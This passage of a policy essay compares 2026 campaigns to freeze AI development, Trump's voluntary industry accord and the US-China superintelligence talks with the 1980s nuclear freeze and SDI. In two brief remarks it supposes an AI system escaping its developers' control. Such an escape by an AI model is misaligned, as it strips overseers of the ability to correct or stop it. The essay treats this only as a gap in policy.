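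Sacks offers a harsher explanation, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would keep smaller competitors out. Reagan made a similar charge when he said foreign agents had helped create the freeze campaign. Both charges have some basis, since Soviet-backed groups joined the freeze movement and people in the technology industry fund several of the campaigns against rapid AI development. But outside money doesn't show that the funders invented the public's worries, and demonstrators have gathered outside Anthropic's offices as well as OpenAI's.

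The larger campaigns have not followed Forsberg's approach. On 20 October people walked out or rallied in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. The national slogan was "Freeze AI Now", but Irreplaceable describes its aims as a say for ordinary people in how AI is used, a fairer economy and a slowdown. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the organiser of the Denver walkout wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Protesters outside OpenAI called on Congress to regulate, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

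The campaign that came closest to Forsberg's bilateral demand was much smaller. On 14 November about 150 people gathered in San Francisco to ask Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. "If only the US slows down, China will gain the lead," one participant argued (translated from Enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*). Trazzi's group had announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide. Hundreds marched in London later that month.

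AI has not yet produced a coalition like the one behind the freeze, although Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) notes that most arguments about AI do not follow the usual political lines. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners for its walkout, including a nurses' union and several environmental and women's groups, but no church body or openly conservative organisation. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that another group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates before the midterms that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Conservatives worried about AI have organised separately.

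### How the governments responded

Reagan answered the freeze with his own arms control proposal, while Trump has mostly answered calls for restraint on AI by leaving it to the companies. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some of the companies had asked for federal and international rules.

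Trump's talks with China have gone a little further. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to open a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed the subject without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). A freeze would need an agreed definition, because inspectors cannot enforce a ban without one.

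"Minimum guardrails" overstates what emerged from Shenzhen. The clearest result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The agreement addresses a danger much like that of 1982, that somebody or something will launch an attack. During the Cold War, a person still had to give the order, and on a few occasions someone refused. The agreement would not cover an AI that escaped its developers' control in a civilian laboratory.

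In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump told other Pacific leaders that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. The two men expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

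Others were pressing for more. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had asked governments to create a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Sonntagsblatt's *"PauseAI": Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI*. In a speech prepared for 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked for cooperation with China on safety. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* reported that he planned to reintroduce a bill in 2027 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Democrats will control Congress by then, but a binding law is much harder to pass than the 1983 freeze resolution, and Trump could veto it.

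### Do promises of technical safety now play the part of SDI?

SDI let people hope for safety from nuclear weapons without an agreement with Moscow. Its closest counterpart in 2026 is the claim that better American AI will protect the country from everyone else's. The Free Beacon called for Americans to stay ahead in finding and fixing security weaknesses, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Like SDI, this approach relies on superior technology and requires nothing from the rival. It also offers no protection against an American system that its developers cannot control.

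Promises to make AI itself safe are less like the promise of missile defence. Edward Teller offered missile defence as a reply to freeze supporters, whereas many people working on AI safety are asking for more time to do it. A method of preventing misalignment would also help both countries if they shared it, and neither would be worse off if the other succeeded. A working missile shield, by contrast, would have left the country without one more exposed.

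SDI made it harder to organise people against the arms race, even though most of them continued to favour a freeze. Evaluators and auditors could still have a similar effect on AI campaigning by reassuring the public, since few voters will find out whether an auditor can stop a company from training a new model. There is no clear sign of this yet. The walkouts in more than 50 cities took place three weeks after the White House accord, but the organisers had probably begun planning them before Trump signed it, so they are weak evidence that the accord failed to reassure people.
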